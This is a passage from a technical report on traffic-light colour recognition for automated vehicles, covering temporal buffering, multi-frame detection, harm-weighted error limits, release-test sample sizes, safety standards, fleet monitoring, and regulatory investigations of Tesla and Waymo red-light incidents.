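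The buffer corrects only short errors. With two cameras each taking 20 images per second, the buffer's nine detections cover about a quarter of a second, so two seconds of glare can fill it with the wrong colour. If a detector finds green but misses the yellow and red that follow, the last green detections keep some weight for up to three seconds, during which a car at 50 km/h travels 42 metres.

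A second approach feeds several frames into the network itself. In *Video-based Traffic Light Recognition by Rockchip RV1126 for Autonomous Driving*, using five frames instead of three raised mAP from 70.7% to 72.7% on DTLD and from 79.6% to 85.8% on a Chinese dataset. Multi-frame networks most clearly outperformed single-frame detectors when something hid part of the signal. On the Chinese data, the two extra frames cut speed from 25 to 13 images per second. This study gives no scores by colour either.

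More frames help only if the errors differ from frame to frame. A detector that misses each red light in a random 20% of frames will find practically all of them within five frames, but if it misses the same 20% of red lights in every frame, recall stays at 80%. In *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems*, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) calculate that a majority vote of five independent sensors, each with a recall of 0.9, has a recall of 0.991. But they also cite a pedestrian-tracking benchmark that casts doubt on independence between frames. One tracker missed 24% of the individual boxes and lost 22% of the people for most of their time in view. If the misses had been random, it would have lost hardly anyone for that long.

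Very bright red lights are likely to cause this kind of persistent error, because the lamp and the exposure may barely change during an approach. The table lists what can still correct each error.

| Error | Possible correction | When it remains |
|---|---|---|
| Red missed in a few frames | Neighbouring frames | The interruption outlasts the buffer |
| Red missed in every frame | A map, if the car treats an unknown state as red | The signal is not on the map |
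| Red read as yellow in every frame | Position of the lit lamp, or a "yellow" that lasts too long | The signal is small, or the car is already close |
| Red read as green in every frame | Position of the lit lamp, or a second signal for the same movement | The signal is small and has no partner |

Maps often lack temporary signals like the construction-site light in the Karlsruhe test, whose red lamp some detectors detected poorly.

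A program can catch some misreadings by checking the order of the colours. A signal does not normally go from red to yellow alone and back to red, so a "yellow" between two reds is probably a misread red. A program should use such rules only to make the car more cautious, because one that treats green as more likely after a long red may accept a false green too easily.

Bloomfield and colleagues describe an earlier system that used a map and found 96% of the red lights within 100 metres. A car can treat the 4% that the system missed as red by default, but this does not correct the 6% of the system's green reports that were wrong.

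### Why equal recall can be the wrong target

The harm an error causes depends on what the vehicle does next. Suppose driving through a red light causes 1,000 units of harm and stopping needlessly at a green one causes 1. Two hypothetical detectors each encounter 500 red and 480 green lights. A car with a map treats every missed light as red, while a car without one drives past the lights it misses.

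| | Detector A | Detector B |
|---|---|---|
| Recall, red and green | 0.95 | 0.90 |
| Red lights missed | 4.8% | 9.98% |
| Red lights read as green | 0.2% | 0.02% |
| Green lights missed | 5% | 10% |
| Harm with a map | 1,024 | 148 |
| Harm without a map | 25,000 | 50,000 |

Detectors A and B each have equal recall for red and green lights. With a map, B causes about a seventh as much harm as A, although it misses twice as many lights. Without a map, B causes twice as much harm as A.

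Equal limits for every colour are still useful because they are simple and don't require anyone to quantify the harm of a crash. A gap in miss rates between colours can also reveal a fault, such as a badly chosen exposure, before it causes an accident. But a developer can meet a limit on that gap by making the detector miss more signals of the colour it detects better.

Setting a minimum recall for each colour prevents a good score on green from making up for a bad one on red, and it doesn't reward closing the gap by making green worse. But it doesn't distinguish missing a red signal from reading it as green, so a detector with a red recall of 0.95 could read the other 5% of red signals as green.

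Limits weighted by harm deal with this directly, but they depend on weights that people will dispute. If needless stops count as 50 units of harm each because they cause rear-end collisions, A and B have similar totals when a map is used, at 2,200 and 2,500. A weighted total can also hide failures in a rare subgroup, since very bright red lights may add little to it even if the detector misses most of them.

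It is probably best to set a strict limit on how often a detector reads red as green, and a minimum detection rate for each colour and for very bright red. Detectors that pass could then be compared by their total errors, weighted by harm. A large gap between colours would be a reason to investigate rather than an automatic failure.

### A release table

To show with 95% confidence that an error rate is below p, a test without a single error needs n lights, where

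(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

For small p, n is about 3/p. The limits below are examples for a car with a map. They apply to the final decision, after the program has combined all frames. Each approach to a signal counts once, however many frames it contains.

| Error | Highest acceptable rate | Approaches needed with no errors | Approaches needed with two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red read as green | 0.1% | 2,995 | 6,294 |
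| Red missed or misread | 1% | 299 | 628 |
| Very bright red missed or misread | 1% | 299 | 628 |
| Yellow missed or misread | 5% | 59 | 124 |
| Green missed or misread | 10% | 29 | 61 |

The developer must choose the number of approaches before the test and cannot add more after a failure. A larger test also gives a good detector a better chance of passing. If the true error rate for red is 0.1%, the detector has a 74% chance of passing a test of 299 approaches that allows no errors, and a 97% chance of passing one of 628 approaches that allows up to two.

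Very bright red may be the hardest row to fill. If 2% of red lights are very bright, roughly the share in Bosch's training images, collecting 299 of them takes about 15,000 approaches to red lights on ordinary drives. The developer can reduce the number of approaches by choosing roads and times of day with difficult light, as long as the approaches cover many junctions. The BSTLD test set has perhaps three yellow phases, far fewer than even the 59 needed for yellow.

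These numbers apply to one version of the system. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that frequent software updates can make the necessary road testing infeasible, because developers must test the same version whose reliability they claim. They describe a statistical method that can use earlier evidence to reduce the test distance to a feasible level, but only if that evidence already justifies fairly high confidence. A developer can cheaply rerun stored drives to test a new detector, but must record new drives to test a new camera.

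### What the standards ask for

ISO 21448, published in 2022, is one of two international documents that cover this kind of failure. It deals with hazards that arise when no part is broken but the system is not good enough for some situation. A low sun behind a red lamp would be a "triggering condition" under this standard. The developer has to look for such conditions, set criteria for acceptable risk, test known dangerous situations, search for unknown ones, and keep watching for new ones after release.

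ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, applies to machine learning in road vehicles. It calls for safety requirements for the trained component, data that meet those requirements, tests, monitoring in use, and an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. Neither document sets a minimum recall for red lights. A table like the one above could form part of that argument, but the developer has to justify the limits in it.

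### Monitoring brightness and hue

Images from cars on the road have no human labels, so a monitoring program cannot calculate recall directly. It can measure the brightness and hue of signal lamps and the share of clipped pixels, and compare these with the values from the release test. It should take these measurements wherever the map places a signal, so that they include the lights that the detector misses.

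The brightness measurements can then provide a rough estimate of recall. Suppose recall in the release test was 0.99 for ordinary red lights and 0.85 for very bright ones. If 2% of red lights are very bright, overall red recall is 0.987. If their share rises to 10%, expected recall falls to 0.976, and a developer who has set a minimum of 0.98 should retest even if the monitoring program has recorded no accidents. This estimate assumes that recall at each brightness has not changed, which only new labelled images can confirm.

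Hue measurements also help to find the cause. If many cars record a new hue at one junction, the lamp has probably changed. If one car records new hues at every junction, its camera or image processing is the more likely cause.

Some signals broadcast their state by radio, which gives the program the correct colour without a human annotator. Polley and colleagues ignored these messages in their evaluation, but a fleet could compare them with the camera's reports for each colour. It is also a warning sign if two signals that control the same movement seem to show different colours.

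Retesting is also necessary after a new camera, a change to exposure or white balance, a retrained detector, a new threshold or a move to a region with different lamps. Repairs need testing too. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that the robotaxi company Waymo updated its software because its cars had passed school buses with flashing red lights, but most of the violations occurred after the company said the update was complete. In November 2026 the US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began examining whether the update was adequate. The cars had at first slowed or stopped, so a failure to see the red lamps is not the obvious explanation, and NHTSA has yet to determine the causes.

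### Investigations of cars that passed red lights

The largest official investigation concerns Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (FSD). NHTSA's *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) covers about 2.9 million vehicles. It lists six reports of crashes, four of which involved injuries, after a car entered an intersection against a red light. It also lists 18 complaints and one media report about behaviour at red signals, including allegations that the system failed to detect or display the correct signal state.

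Several incidents happened at the same intersection in Joppa, Maryland, where Tesla has since taken action. The repetition suggests a persistent error, but the error could be in the map, the choice of signal, the planning or the colour recognition. In at least some cases, the car seems to have stopped completely before it drove on.

NHTSA has asked about colour recognition without reaching a finding. Its *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025) told Tesla to state, for each crash, which signal state the system perceived, whether this was accurate, and whether it conflicted with the map. NHTSA later extended the deadline to 23 February 2026 (Ott, *Tesla granted more time in US investigation into its self-driving tech*, 2026). In March, the Associated Press still listed the red-light investigation as open (*Tesla faces wider probe of self-driving feature*, 2026).

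That article is mainly about a separate investigation, into nine crashes in which Tesla's cameras did not detect road hazards in fog, glare and similar conditions. NHTSA has moved that investigation to an engineering analysis, a more serious stage that can lead to a recall. The investigation concerns poor visibility in general and is not evidence that detectors miss some signal colours more than others.

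After a Waymo robotaxi drove through a red light in Dallas, the company said that the signal looked "heavily dimmed" from the right-turn lane, according to FOX 4's *Waymo robotaxi runs red light at busy Dallas intersection*. This is the company's explanation, not an investigator's finding, and it does not establish whether the car missed the red light or mistook it for another colour.
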